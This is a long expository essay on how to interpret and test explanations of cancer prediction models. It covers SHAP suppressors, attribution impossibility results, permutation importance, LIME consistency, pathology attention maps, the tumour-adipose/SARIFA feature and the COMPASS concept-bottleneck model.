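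A patient's tumour burden is 1 unit above average, and her poor kidney function raises the marker by another 2 units, so her marker is 3 above average. Her creatinine is 2 above average, and the model correctly predicts 1. Interventional SHAP gives the marker +3 and creatinine −2, which makes her poor kidney function look protective on the chart.

Conditional SHAP reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If tumour burden and kidney function vary independently and by the same amount, the marker gets +1.25 and creatinine gets −0.25. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that explanation methods tend to give importance to suppressors even in linear settings like this one.

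The value of −2 faithfully describes the model, because entering a higher creatinine lowers the prediction. It would mislead a doctor who wanted to know whether creatinine is related to prognosis. It would also mislead a reviewer who removed creatinine for having the wrong sign, since the model would then predict less well.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They therefore object to the common practice of scoring explanations by removing the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much the model's accuracy falls. This practice rewards methods that rank suppressors highly, and suppressors are inputs that improve predictions without being associated with the outcome themselves. The objection is sound if the aim is to find shortcuts or new biology, but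 a ranking meant to measure what the model relies on should include suppressors.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether attributions reflect what a model has learned. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, using three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to identify the animal. In the second, it was on half of each, and in the third there were no watermarks. They then explained the networks with five attribution methods, including a variant of SHAP and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used on the network for 38 cancers.

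The first network had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Its AUC fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second network scored 0.89 on both. The attribution methods barely distinguished the two networks. For all the networks, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2–3% of the variation in its importance.

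The third network is weaker evidence against the methods. It was trained without watermarks, yet the methods gave watermarks even more importance there. But watermarks lowered its AUC from 0.90 to 0.87, so they did affect its output. The comparison between the first two networks is stronger evidence, because only one of them relied on the watermarks.

The researchers conclude that the attributions mostly followed how bright or sharp-edged each part of the picture was. They used one type of network, everyday photographs and default settings. Clinical variables such as blood results have no brightness or edges, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to a SHAP chart of them.

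Their suggested remedy, which combines the model with a separate statistical test of each input on its own, does transfer. In survival data, the test could be a Cox model with one input.

| | Associated with the outcome on its own | Not associated on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on it** | informative input, such as the serum marker | probable suppressor, such as creatinine |
| **Model does not rely on it** | informative but unused, such as B in model 1 | probably irrelevant |

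The test can misclassify an input that matters only in combination with another. A gene that raises risk in men and lowers it equally in women would show no association overall, so a model that used it correctly would appear to be using a suppressor. Small studies also miss real associations, so an input should count as "not associated" only if the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to be useful.

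### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use a SHAP chart to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, these predictions can be no better than guessing.

The table shows two invented models that predict risk from one tumour marker. The patient has a marker level of 50, and both models predict an average risk of 20% in the reference group.

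| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk at level 45 | 27% | 33% |
| Predicted risk at level 50 (the patient) | 30% | 30% |
| Predicted risk at level 55 | 33% | 27% |
| Attribution for the marker | +10 points | +10 points |

A lower marker would reduce her predicted risk in model P but increase it in model Q. Anyone who sees only "+10 points" must predict the same effect for both models. If a rule for reading the chart is right about P 70% of the time, it is right about Q only 30% of the time.

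The theorem shows that such pairs always exist under the following conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference average.
- If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, the attribution for each input depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies this condition and the previous one.
- The input can take a continuous range of values, and some of the reference group lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
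- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

A feature can also get an attribution of zero when the model relies on it. If model P's average prediction in the reference group were 30%, the marker would get zero, but the prediction would still change with the marker. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers who used Shapley values to decide which eligibility rules a clinical trial could relax. Those researchers took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, but a value near zero doesn't show this.

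The theorem means that a SHAP chart alone can't rule out the misleading cases, though not every chart is misleading. In a linear model, dividing the attribution by the patient's distance from the average gives the weight, so the chart does reveal what a change would do. The model's gradient also gives the right answer for very small changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one family of fairly simple curves, under stated conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time.

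To see whether this happens in practice, they trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They then tested whether attribution methods could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients, a related method, did about as well as guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

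The right answers for this comparison came from making 20 copies of each case, changing one input by a different amount in each copy, and running the model on all of them. A clinician who wants to know how the prediction would change if the marker fell from 50 to 45 can likewise enter 45 and read the result. The theorem does not apply to this test, because the test uses the model's predictions and not a summary of them. The user does have to specify which input changes, by how much, and what happens to the other inputs.

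### Shuffling an input, and dropping it

Changing one patient's inputs shows which inputs matter for that patient's prediction. To test what the model relies on across all patients, analysts usually use permutation importance. Without changing the model, they shuffle one input's values among the patients and measure how much the model's error increases.

Shuffling can create patients with impossible combinations of values when inputs are correlated. Conditional permutation avoids most of these by exchanging values only between similar patients, such as shuffling tumour size among patients with the same stage. Langbein and colleagues describe a version that replaces an input's real values with artificial ones, called knockoffs, which keep its correlations with the other inputs but carry no information about the outcome beyond what those inputs provide.

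A drop-and-refit test compares the model with one trained without the input, using new patients.

The tests can give very different results for the same input. The table applies them to the two marker models and to the creatinine model. Each model starts with no error, and predicting the average for everyone would give an average squared error of 1. (The creatinine column assumes that tumour burden and kidney function follow independent bell curves with the same spread.)

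| Test | A in model 1 | B in model 1 | A or B in model 2 | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle among all patients | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shuffle among similar patients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop and refit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the first test shows that model 1 uses A and not B. The error of 2 is larger than the error from predicting the average for everyone, because the model still uses values of A that now belong to other patients. The error therefore doesn't measure how much information A contains.

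Ordinary shuffling can also make an important group of inputs look unimportant. If a model spread its weight evenly over ten identical markers, shuffling any one would raise the error by only 0.02. Shuffling all ten together, so that each patient received another patient's full set, would raise it by 2. Overlapping inputs are worth testing as a group as well as one at a time.

If conditional permutation gives a result of zero for an input, the model may still use that input, but it gets nothing from it that the other inputs don't also provide. In model 1, A can only be exchanged between patients with the same B, and they all have the same A, so shuffling changes nothing. With real data, the result depends on how the analyst defines similar patients, because shuffling within groups that are too broad still creates some impossible patients, while shuffling within groups that are too narrow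 hardly changes the values.

Drop-and-refit measures how well a new model can predict from the remaining inputs. When the analyst drops A, the new model uses B instead. Similarly, in the breast cancer study with two measures of lymph node spread, removing either one alone made no significant difference. Such a result could lead someone to remove both, but in the marker example that raises the error from 0 to 1 and makes the model useless.

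Creatinine affects the result of every test, even though it can't predict the outcome on its own. Identifying a suppressor like this also requires the separate test of whether the variable is associated with the outcome.

With survival data, the analyst needs an error measure that allows for censoring. Langbein and colleagues use the Brier score at a series of times. They applied permutation importance to a Cox model and a random survival forest for breast cancer recurrence. Both models relied mostly on progesterone receptor level, the number of positive nodes, tumour grade, age and hormone therapy, particularly for predictions between about 500 and 2,200 days. Langbein and colleagues warn that this kind of importance can vary over time even for inputs with a constant effect.

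The choice of measure also matters, because the C-index would miss any error that left the order of patients intact.

### Repeating the training

The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so analysts usually repeat the shuffle and average the results. They can also retrain the model with a new random seed, the number that fixes the training program's random choices, to see how much the ranking depends on those choices. Retraining on random resamples of the patients also shows how much the ranking depends on which patients were in the study.

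In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examine how retraining affects SHAP rankings. In boosting, the first tree might choose input A over an almost identical input B by a tiny margin. That tree removes much of the signal the two share, so B is less useful to later trees. With a different random seed, the first tree might choose B instead. In the researchers' idealised model of boosting, when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, being chosen first can give one about 5 times the importance of the other. They expect random forests to share the importance more evenly.

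One preprint proves that when inputs are interchangeable, no ranking can describe each model correctly, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. It also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The core argument is short and convincing, since models that use different inputs should have different rankings. The other claims need more caution, because the formulas for boosting rest on simplifying assumptions and the preprint misdescribes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that two properties of attributions cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

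Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average each input's SHAP values, and report a tie when the difference between two inputs is small relative to its variation across the models. Suppose the value for tumour size is on average 0.02 higher than the value for node count, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across 25 models. Dividing 0.02 by 0.10/√25 gives 1.0, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the inputs are tied.

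With 400 models, the same figures give 4.0, and tumour size clearly ranks first on average. If the differences follow a bell curve, though, the node count would still rank first in about 42% of the individual models. The average describes what such models tend to use, but a hospital that has installed one of them needs the attributions for that model, even if retraining would change them.

### LIME and SHAP on Dutch registry data

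Random variation can also come from the explanation method itself. Jansen, Geleijnse and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Explainability in Breast Cancer Survival*, measured this with data from 46,284 patients in the Netherlands Cancer Registry who had surgery for breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Their XGBoost model predicted ten-year survival from six inputs with an AUC of 0.78. They ran LIME 100 times on each patient in the test set and counted how often an input's contribution had the same sign in every run. They also checked whether LIME and SHAP agreed on the sign.

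| Input | LIME gave the same sign in all 100 runs | LIME and SHAP agreed on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Age | over 98% | 97.5% |
| Tumour stage | over 98% | 99.6% |
| Tumour grade | over 98% | 99.9% |
| Share of removed nodes with cancer | 74% | 95.9% |
| Tumour size | 55% | 91.9% |
| Number of nodes removed | 8% | 87.8% |

The review by Ladbury and colleagues quoted an overall agreement of 95.4%, which is the average of the last column. This average hides the weak result for the number of nodes removed. It also covers only the direction of each contribution, so two methods could agree on every direction and still rank the inputs differently.

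The 8% may exaggerate the problem, because one contrary run in 100 was enough for a patient to count as inconsistent. If each run had a 2.5% chance of giving the less common sign, only about 8% of patients would have the same sign in all 100 runs. This input was also the least important according to SHAP, and small contributions can easily change sign. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the signs also vary because LIME loses information when it divides continuous inputs into a few broad categories. They found much less variation for grade and stage, which are already categories.

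For age, the methods disagreed mainly between 65 and 68. Jansen and colleagues suggest that this is the turning point at which age goes from favouring survival to favouring death. But in a linear model, the SHAP value for age changes sign at the reference group's average age, so an older reference group would give a later turning point. The result therefore doesn't justify treating a woman of 69 differently from one of 64.

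A direct test can often resolve a disagreement between two attribution methods. For example, an analyst can enter 1 removed node and then 16 for the same patient and compare the model's predictions. The test is also useful when the methods agree, because both could make the same error.

### Equally accurate models with different inputs

Several models often predict about equally well but rely on different inputs, and Models 1 and 2 are an extreme case. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed measuring these differences with model class reliance, which gives the lowest and highest reliance on each input among all models of one type that predict nearly as well as the best one.

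In the marker example, any model that gives A a weight of w and B a weight of 1 − w makes the same predictions. Shuffling A raises the error by 2w², so for weights between 0 and 1 the increase ranges from 0 to 2. The lower limit of 0 means that a model can predict equally well without using A. If the lower limit for an input is well above zero, every good model of that type relies on it, which is much stronger evidence of the input's importance than a high rank in one chart. A different type of model might still predict as well without it.

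In an example from outside oncology, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained four types of model on data from 1,500 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy. The same three inputs ranked highest in all four, but the order of the other seven differed. Body mass index came last in the decision tree and in logistic regression, seventh in a support vector machine and third in a boosted model. These four models can't establish the full range that model class reliance is meant to capture.

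In a similar case in oncology, Nguyen and Guilloux explained three models of breast cancer survival, but they too compared only a few models and did not measure the range.

When inputs overlap, Salih and colleagues recommend training several models and choosing the one whose ranking of inputs changes least as the top inputs are removed. This could help someone who wants a stable list of predictors, but a stable ranking may still misdescribe the model, and the chosen model may predict less well in new patients.

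### When the explanation is another model

A surrogate is a simple, readable model that stands in for a complex one. The analyst usually trains it on the complex model's predictions. Its fidelity is how closely its predictions match the complex model's for patients left out of the surrogate's training data.

Huang, Lu and Ma (2026), in *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis*, trained their surrogate differently. They studied 505 patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer, 112 of whom died. A neural network estimated the risk of death week by week from hospital computer logs showing which staff had read or written each patient's notes. They explained the network with a surrogate logistic regression based on simpler summaries of staff activity.

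The logistic regression was trained on whether each patient died, not on the network's estimates, so it is a second model of survival. Its coefficients show which kinds of staff activity were associated with death or survival in these patients, given the other inputs, but not which activity the network used.

Two models of the same outcome can disagree about many patients. If each is right for 80 of 100 patients, they could be wrong about entirely different people and disagree on 40. The paper's main text doesn't report how closely the network and the logistic regression agree. The supplement covers how stable the surrogate's explanations are when it is retrained, but they could be stable even if the surrogate differs from the network.

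Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are not a direct breakdown of the network's calculation, yet they use them in their first case study to investigate why the network's estimate fell for one patient in week 9. The surrogate linked nursing, internal medicine and radiology activity with lower risk, but the network may have responded to something else.

The system also has a "what-if" panel, in which the user reduces one kind of activity and sees a new risk. It calculates this as follows, where b is the surrogate's coefficient and x is the amount of activity:

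new log odds = log odds of the network's estimate − b × percentage reduction/100 × |x|

The network provides only the starting estimate. In the case study, a 20% reduction in surgical activity raised one patient's average risk from 86.5% to 96.9% and another's from 46.0% to 50.6%. The panel would have shown the same increases for a network that used no information about surgeons, if its starting estimates were the same.

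To make the logistic regression a true surrogate, the researchers could train it on the network's weekly estimates and test how well the two models agree in new patients. But even a surrogate that matched the network's predictions perfectly might use different inputs, as Rudin pointed out. To find out whether the network relies on surgical activity, the researchers could remove some of the surgeons' entries from its input and rerun the network.

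## Checking image and gene-expression models through features people can recognise

Researchers can easily remove a lymph node count from a model's inputs and rerun it, but a digital microscope slide can contain billions of pixels. To check a model that reads slides, they need larger units that people can recognise, such as a patch of tumour growing into fat. Models of gene activity raise the same problem, because few clinicians could judge 15,000 separate gene readings. An estimate of how many immune cells a tumour contains is something many of them could judge.

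### From a slide to a risk score

A whole-slide image is a high-resolution scan of a thin slice of stained tissue. It is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches. Developers usually know how long each patient lived but not which patches contain the relevant tissue, so the network has to learn that in training.

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind, built at Google with slides from Graz in Austria. One network finds the tumour. A second converts each patch of tumour, about half a millimetre wide, into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists over all the patient's patches and passes the average to a Cox formula. One group of 1,239 patients had 2.6 million patches, about 2,000 each.

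Many other models replace the plain average with attention, which is a learned weight for each patch. If the final step is a weighted sum, the patient's score is

risk score = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ

where r is the score that the model would give a patch on its own, a is the patch's attention, and the attention weights add up to 1. With a plain average, every a is 1/n. The table shows an invented slide with only three patches.

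| Patch | Attention | Score on its own | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: well-formed tumour glands | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B: tumour cells beside fat | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| C: fibrous tissue | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | +0.4 |

### Where the model looked, and what it found there

An attention map colours each patch by its attention, so patch A would be the brightest on this slide. But patch A lowers the predicted risk, and patch B contributes most. A map of the contributions would show this. An attention map doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a pathologist might well conclude from it that the model had found something dangerous in patch A.

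Grad-CAM and occlusion produce heatmaps without attention weights. Grad-CAM takes the patterns that a network detects in its late layers, weights each by how strongly the output responds to it, and colours the places where the heavily weighted patterns occur. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes.

The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists as a strength of attention that it can identify influential patches when only the slide's overall label is known. Attention also needs little extra computation, because the model calculates the weights anyway. *ReaMIL* (2026) cautions that several highly weighted patches may be redundant, that the highlighted patches may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that the rest of the slide may also be predictive.

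Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the model is responding. A bright patch at the edge of a tumour contains cancer cells, fibrous tissue, fat, immune cells and a particular shade of stain, and the model could be responding to any of them. *SAGE* (2026) makes this criticism of survival models built on attention. To address it, the paper uses networks trained on both pathology images and text to match the attention weights to a dictionary of pathology concepts, then combines the results over many patients. In seven groups of patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the resulting profiles reflected some known biology. This makes them plausible, but they could still be unfaithful to the model, because they start from attention weights and depend on a second network to name the tissue correctly.

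The colours can mislead too. If a model divided its attention equally among 2,000 patches, each would get 0.05%. If the actual weights ran from 0.045% to 0.055%, software that stretches the colour scale to fit each slide would still show some patches in deep blue and others in bright red. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) reports that a standard attention model's maps of real slides were often close to uniform when drawn on the same colour scale as another model's. The paper promotes a competing method, but anyone can repeat the check by printing the range of weights next to the map.

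### Removing the highlighted regions

The usual test of a heatmap is to delete the highlighted regions, most important first, and measure the model's confidence in its answer. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with nothing and adds the regions back, and confidence should rise quickly.

*CAR-MIL* (2026) reports a deletion test on artificial data. As the patches with the most attention were removed, confidence fell steadily in the paper's own model but not in a standard attention model. The paper's model learns its attention partly by comparing it with a counterfactual version.

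*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) tested Grad-CAM maps on images of colorectal tissue. A good map gives a low area under the confidence curve for deletion and a high one for insertion. The weakest model in the comparison scored 0.68 for deletion and 0.41 for insertion, and the paper's own model did best. However, each test evaluated a model and its map together, so a bad result could mean that the map was inaccurate or that the model relied on the whole image.

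These tests suit classification, where there is a single answer to be confident about. Survival models need a different version because some patches raise the risk and others lower it. Deleting patch A from the invented slide and rescaling the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25 raises the risk score from 0.4 to 2.5. Patch A had the most weight and lowered the risk, so this rise is no evidence that the attention was wrong. A fairer test would delete the patches that supposedly raise the risk, check that the score falls, and compare the fall with the effect of deleting the same number of randomly chosen patches.

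### Sorting the tumour into 200 kinds of patch

Wulczyn and colleagues instead looked for recurring types of tissue that could account for their model's scores. They developed the model with data from 3,652 patients who had stage II or III colorectal cancer, using 2,439 for training and the rest for tuning. They then tested it on 1,239 other patients from the same period (1984–2007) and on 738 from 2008–13. The AUC for predicting death from colorectal cancer within five years was 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second.

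The model's score added prognostic information to what was in the pathology report. Adding the score to a Cox model with nine standard features raised the AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second. The standard features, including tumour depth, number of affected nodes and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in the score.

To find out what else might explain it, they sorted the patches by appearance:

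1. A separate network, trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike, converted 100,000 tumour patches into lists of numbers. It had no information about survival.
2. A clustering program grouped patches with similar lists. The researchers tried between 10 and 500 clusters and kept 200, which gave the best fit to the model's scores in the tuning patients.
3. For each test patient, they calculated the percentage of tumour patches in each cluster.
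4. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the model's score from those percentages.

The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in the first test group and 80% in the second. Ten selected clusters explained 57% and 61%. Pathologists named those ten without knowing the model's scores or the patients' outcomes. For each cluster, they examined 15 patches from different patients, chosen as the closest to the cluster's centre, and recorded the amount of tumour, fibrous tissue, fat and immune cells on a standard form.

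This regression is a true surrogate, and the percentages measure how well it approximates the model. But the researchers fitted it separately in each test group, so they did not show that one set of coefficients works in new patients. Some coefficients differed greatly between the groups. For example, the coefficient for one cluster of intermediate-grade tumour was −0.23 in the first group and −0.04 in the second, where it was no longer statistically significant.

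### An out-of-focus cluster

The pathologists described one of the ten clusters as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. Patches in this cluster had an average score of −0.86, among the lowest of the ten, so they counted towards a better prognosis. Blur depends on the scanner and on how flat the tissue lies on the glass, and has no effect on how long a patient lives.

A heatmap would probably have coloured these patches as low-risk tumour, and nobody would have seen the blur at whole-slide magnification. The written description revealed the blur, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on it, because low-grade tumour alone could explain the low scores. The cluster's coefficient was also not statistically significant in the second test group. Researchers could settle the question by artificially blurring sharp patches and rerunning the model. Lower scores would show that it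 responds to blur. Slides also carry traces of the hospital that prepared them, which a description of the tissue may not reveal.

### Tumour cells beside fat

The cluster most strongly linked to high risk, which the researchers called the tumour-adipose feature, contained small groups of poorly or moderately differentiated tumour cells next to fat. When they ran the model on individual patches, those in this cluster scored 2.76 on average, and no other cluster averaged more than 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading the lymphatic or blood vessels, a well-known sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03.

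Five of the paper's co-authors then tried to recognise the feature. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and judged 200 new ones, half of which came from the cluster. Three researchers who were not anatomic pathologists agreed with the clustering program on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the new patches, and two pathologists agreed with it on 87.0% and 90.5%.

The even split made the task easier than it would be on a real slide. Suppose only one patch in 50 shows the feature, and someone correctly classifies 90% of the patches with it and 90% of those without it. In 1,000 patches, she would mark 18 of the 20 that show the feature and 98 of the 980 that don't, so fewer than one in six of her marks would be correct.

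The feature also predicted survival on its own. The percentage of a patient's patches that belonged to the cluster had an AUC of 0.66 in the first test group and 0.68 in the second, close to the full model's 0.70 and 0.69. It still predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category, T3. Comparing patients within one category reduces the influence of depth, which could otherwise explain the result because a tumour usually has to grow deep into the bowel wall to reach fat.

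The similar AUCs don't show that the model mostly measures tumour beside fat, because equally accurate scores can disagree about many patients, and even all 200 clusters left 20–27% of the variation in the model's score unexplained. The high patch scores are better evidence because they come from the model itself, although patches beside fat may share some other property. A more direct test would be to leave those patches out and recalculate each patient's score. If they made up 10% of a patient's tumour and scored 2.76, and her other patches averaged 0, her score would fall from 0.28 to 0. The fall across all patients would show how much the model relies on this tissue.

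### Pathologists had found nearly the same thing

L'Imperio and colleagues then asked pathologists to look for the feature in 258 colon cancers. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues report in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* that 46% of the cancers had it and that it predicted survival independently, whether the pathologists recorded only its presence or also its extent. The pathologists agreed on whether it was widespread with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two pathologists in the original experiment agreed on 93.5% of patches, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87 if each marked half of them. Judging how much of a tumour shows the feature is harder than classifying a small patch.

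Pathologists in Germany had meanwhile described a similar feature without using a model. They named it SARIFA, for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. It requires direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or fibrous reaction between them. The machine-derived feature requires only that the tumour cells and fat cells be close to each other.

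Reitsam and colleagues examined 175 of the published patches from the tumour-adipose cluster and found SARIFA in 117 of them (67%). It was absent from all 125 comparison patches. All 25 patches closest to the cluster's centre showed direct contact between tumour and fat, but only 16 of 25 chosen at random did. Since the pathologists had named the clusters from central patches, the names describe typical members better than the whole group. Some of the patches without SARIFA had fibrous tissue between the tumour and the fat, some had only mucus touching the fat, and in some the supposed tumour was inflammation or clusters of nerve cells.

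*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, by Krogue and colleagues, reports a similar mixture in the cluster most strongly linked to lymph node spread, which consisted of inflammatory cells and fat with occasional tumour cells. They warn that a single cluster may combine several features, so that no definition fits every patch. Reitsam and colleagues found SARIFA in only 11 of 35 patches from that study.

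To see whether direct contact between tumour cells and fat matters, Reitsam and colleagues looked at 138 colorectal cancers in TCGA without SARIFA. Tumour cells were near fat in 45 of them, but these patients did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93. The researchers suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the difference in survival. But with so few patients, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of closeness alone, and overall survival did tend to be shorter in the 45.

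The evidence on SARIFA itself has grown since then. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups of patients, 5,932 in total. After adjustment for other prognostic features, patients with SARIFA had 1.77 times the hazard of death from their cancer compared with those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). Kappa for agreement between readers ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. The results were consistent across several countries, but all the studies were retrospective, the researchers could not test for unpublished negative results, and some of them had helped to develop SARIFA.

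This makes it very likely that contact between tumour and fat is a real prognostic sign in colorectal cancer. It is much weaker evidence about the Google model, because the meta-analysis would have had the same result if the model had never existed, or if it had given those patches high scores because of their colour.

### Models that must use named quantities

Instead of searching for recognisable features afterwards, developers can build them into the model. A concept bottleneck model first converts the raw data into a short list of named quantities, or concepts, and then predicts the outcome from that list:

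raw data → named concepts → prediction

If the second step is a simple formula, a clinician can read it as she would a Cox model. She can also change one concept, keep the others fixed and see exactly how the prediction changes.

COMPASS, which Shen, Moon and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, applies this design to immunotherapy. It summarises the activity of 15,672 genes in a tumour sample taken before treatment into 132 established gene signatures, and then into 43 concepts that describe immune cells and other aspects of the tumour and its surroundings. It uses these concepts and the cancer type to predict whether the tumour will respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors. According to Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, the developers first trained the model on 10,184 tumours without using treatment outcomes, and then used data from 1,133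 treated patients in 16 groups.

When COMPASS's developers left each group out of training in turn and predicted its responses, the model's average accuracy was 8.5% higher than the next-best method's. In a bladder cancer trial also kept out of training, 86% of predicted responders were alive after a year, compared with 40% of predicted non-responders. But the data included no similar patients who had other treatments, so the developers could not tell whether the model predicts the effect of immunotherapy or a better outlook under any treatment. They advise against using it alone to deny anyone immunotherapy.

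COMPASS performed much worse in an outside evaluation. Liang, Chhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability*, tested it on three groups of patients that its developers had not used, and its AUC ranged from 0.31 to 0.55. The other four models that used the same kind of gene data were also unreliable, although three of them reached an AUC of 0.75 or more in at least one group. One of those AUCs was 1.00, which probably reflects overfitting. The preprint appeared three months before the *Nature Medicine* paper, so Liang and colleagues probably tested an earlier version of COMPASS. Differences in how laboratories process samples may also have contributed to the poor results. The evaluation still shows that a model can have sensible-sounding concepts and rank patients no better than chance.

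ecancer's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs* contrasts the design with black-box predictions. That is fair for the step from the concepts to the prediction. The step from the genes to the concepts runs through a transformer, a large neural network of the type used in language models, and nobody can follow that by hand. Zitnik Lab (2026), the Harvard group behind COMPASS, goes further and says that the model "highlights the biology driving that response". A low B-cell score might lower the prediction because B cells help the treatment to work, or because tumours with few B cells differ in some other way. Changing the score inside the model can't distinguish these explanations.

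### Does the B-cell score measure B cells?

Researchers can test whether a concept measures what it is named after. For a B-cell score, the obvious test is to stain the same tumours for a B-cell marker, count the stained cells under a microscope and compare the counts with the scores. The tumours should come from patients whose data the developers did not use. The comparison should be made separately for each cancer type, because a score can track differences between lung and kidney cancers but not those among lung cancers.

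A score can correlate strongly with the B-cell count without measuring B cells specifically. Tumours with many B cells often have many T cells too, so a score for general inflammation would also correlate with the B-cell count. If a score had a correlation of 0.6 with B cells and 0.7 with T cells, "B-cell score" would be a poor name for it. Researchers can test whether a score is specific to B cells by adding known amounts of genetic material from B cells to a sample. The B-cell score should rise with the amount added, and the T-cell score should hardly change.

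Developers should repeat the comparison after the final round of training. If they adjust the concepts to improve the predictions of response, a score can pick up other useful information while keeping its name. Suppose B cells make up 10% of the cells in each of two tumours, but one has a B-cell score of 0.2 and the other 0.8, and the model predicts response rates of 20% and 50%. If all their other concept scores are the same, the 30-point difference can't come from the number of B cells. It could come from measurement error, the state of the cells or something unrelated to them. Developers can detect this across many patients by checking whether the score still predicts response among tumours with the same measured count. They can also replace the scores in the model with the measured counts, on the same scale, and see whether its accuracy drops.

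The same tests work for image models. If a model outputs the percentage of tumour in contact with fat, pathologists can measure that percentage on new slides without seeing the model's value. They should include patches far from the centre of the cluster, where the tumour-adipose label was least reliable.

### What a doctor can verify in a test report

ArteraAI Prostate, a commercial test that doctors in the United States use, combines digital images of a prostate biopsy with clinical information such as age and PSA. It estimates the long-term risk that the cancer will spread and, for some patients, predicts whether adding a short course of hormone therapy to radiotherapy will help.

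A doctor who receives a report like this can confirm that it belongs to the right patient and biopsy and that the PSA, stage and other clinical entries are correct. A pathologist can recheck the grade on the slide. Both can also check whether the patient resembles those in the validation studies, and whether the predicted risks matched those patients' outcomes. The relevant evidence for the hormone therapy result is a randomised trial showing that the treatment helped patients with a positive result more than those with a negative one.

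None of this lets them check how much the image contributed. If the report gives a 12% risk of spread, the doctor can't tell whether it would have been 6% with a different biopsy image and the same clinical details, or which tissue made the difference. A heatmap would give the pathologist a location to examine. If the report named and measured a feature, such as "cribriform glands in 15% of the tumour" (a growth pattern linked to worse outcomes), the pathologist could confirm or dispute the measurement.

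The manufacturer could make more of the calculation checkable by also reporting the risk estimated from the clinical information alone and the risk estimated after removing the patches that contain the named feature. If the full estimate were 12%, the estimate without those patches 11% and the clinical estimate 6%, the pathologist would know that the cribriform glands explained only 1 of the 6 percentage points added by the image, even if the glands were real and dangerous.

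## Testing for shortcuts behind a plausible explanation

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the study data for a reason that may not hold in other patients or hospitals. Shortcuts are easy to miss when a model comes with a medically sensible explanation, because people are less likely to look for another one. For example, an explanation may point to cribriform glands, and a pathologist may confirm that the tumour contains them, even though the model's accuracy comes from something else, such as the colour of the slide's stain.

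In the best-known cases of false reassurance, developers had published a biological explanation of why their models based on CT scans or gene activity worked. Researchers have also found shortcuts in digital pathology models, but they had trained those models themselves to test them, so there was no published explanation to mislead anyone.

### A texture signature that mostly measured size

In radiomics, researchers measure many features of a tumour's brightness, shape and texture on a scan. In 2014, a team selected four of 440 such features and used them in a Cox model fitted to 422 patients with lung cancer. The model's C-index was between 0.65 and 0.69 in three outside groups of patients with lung or head and neck cancer. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, count three further successful validations in outside patients and more than a thousand citations.

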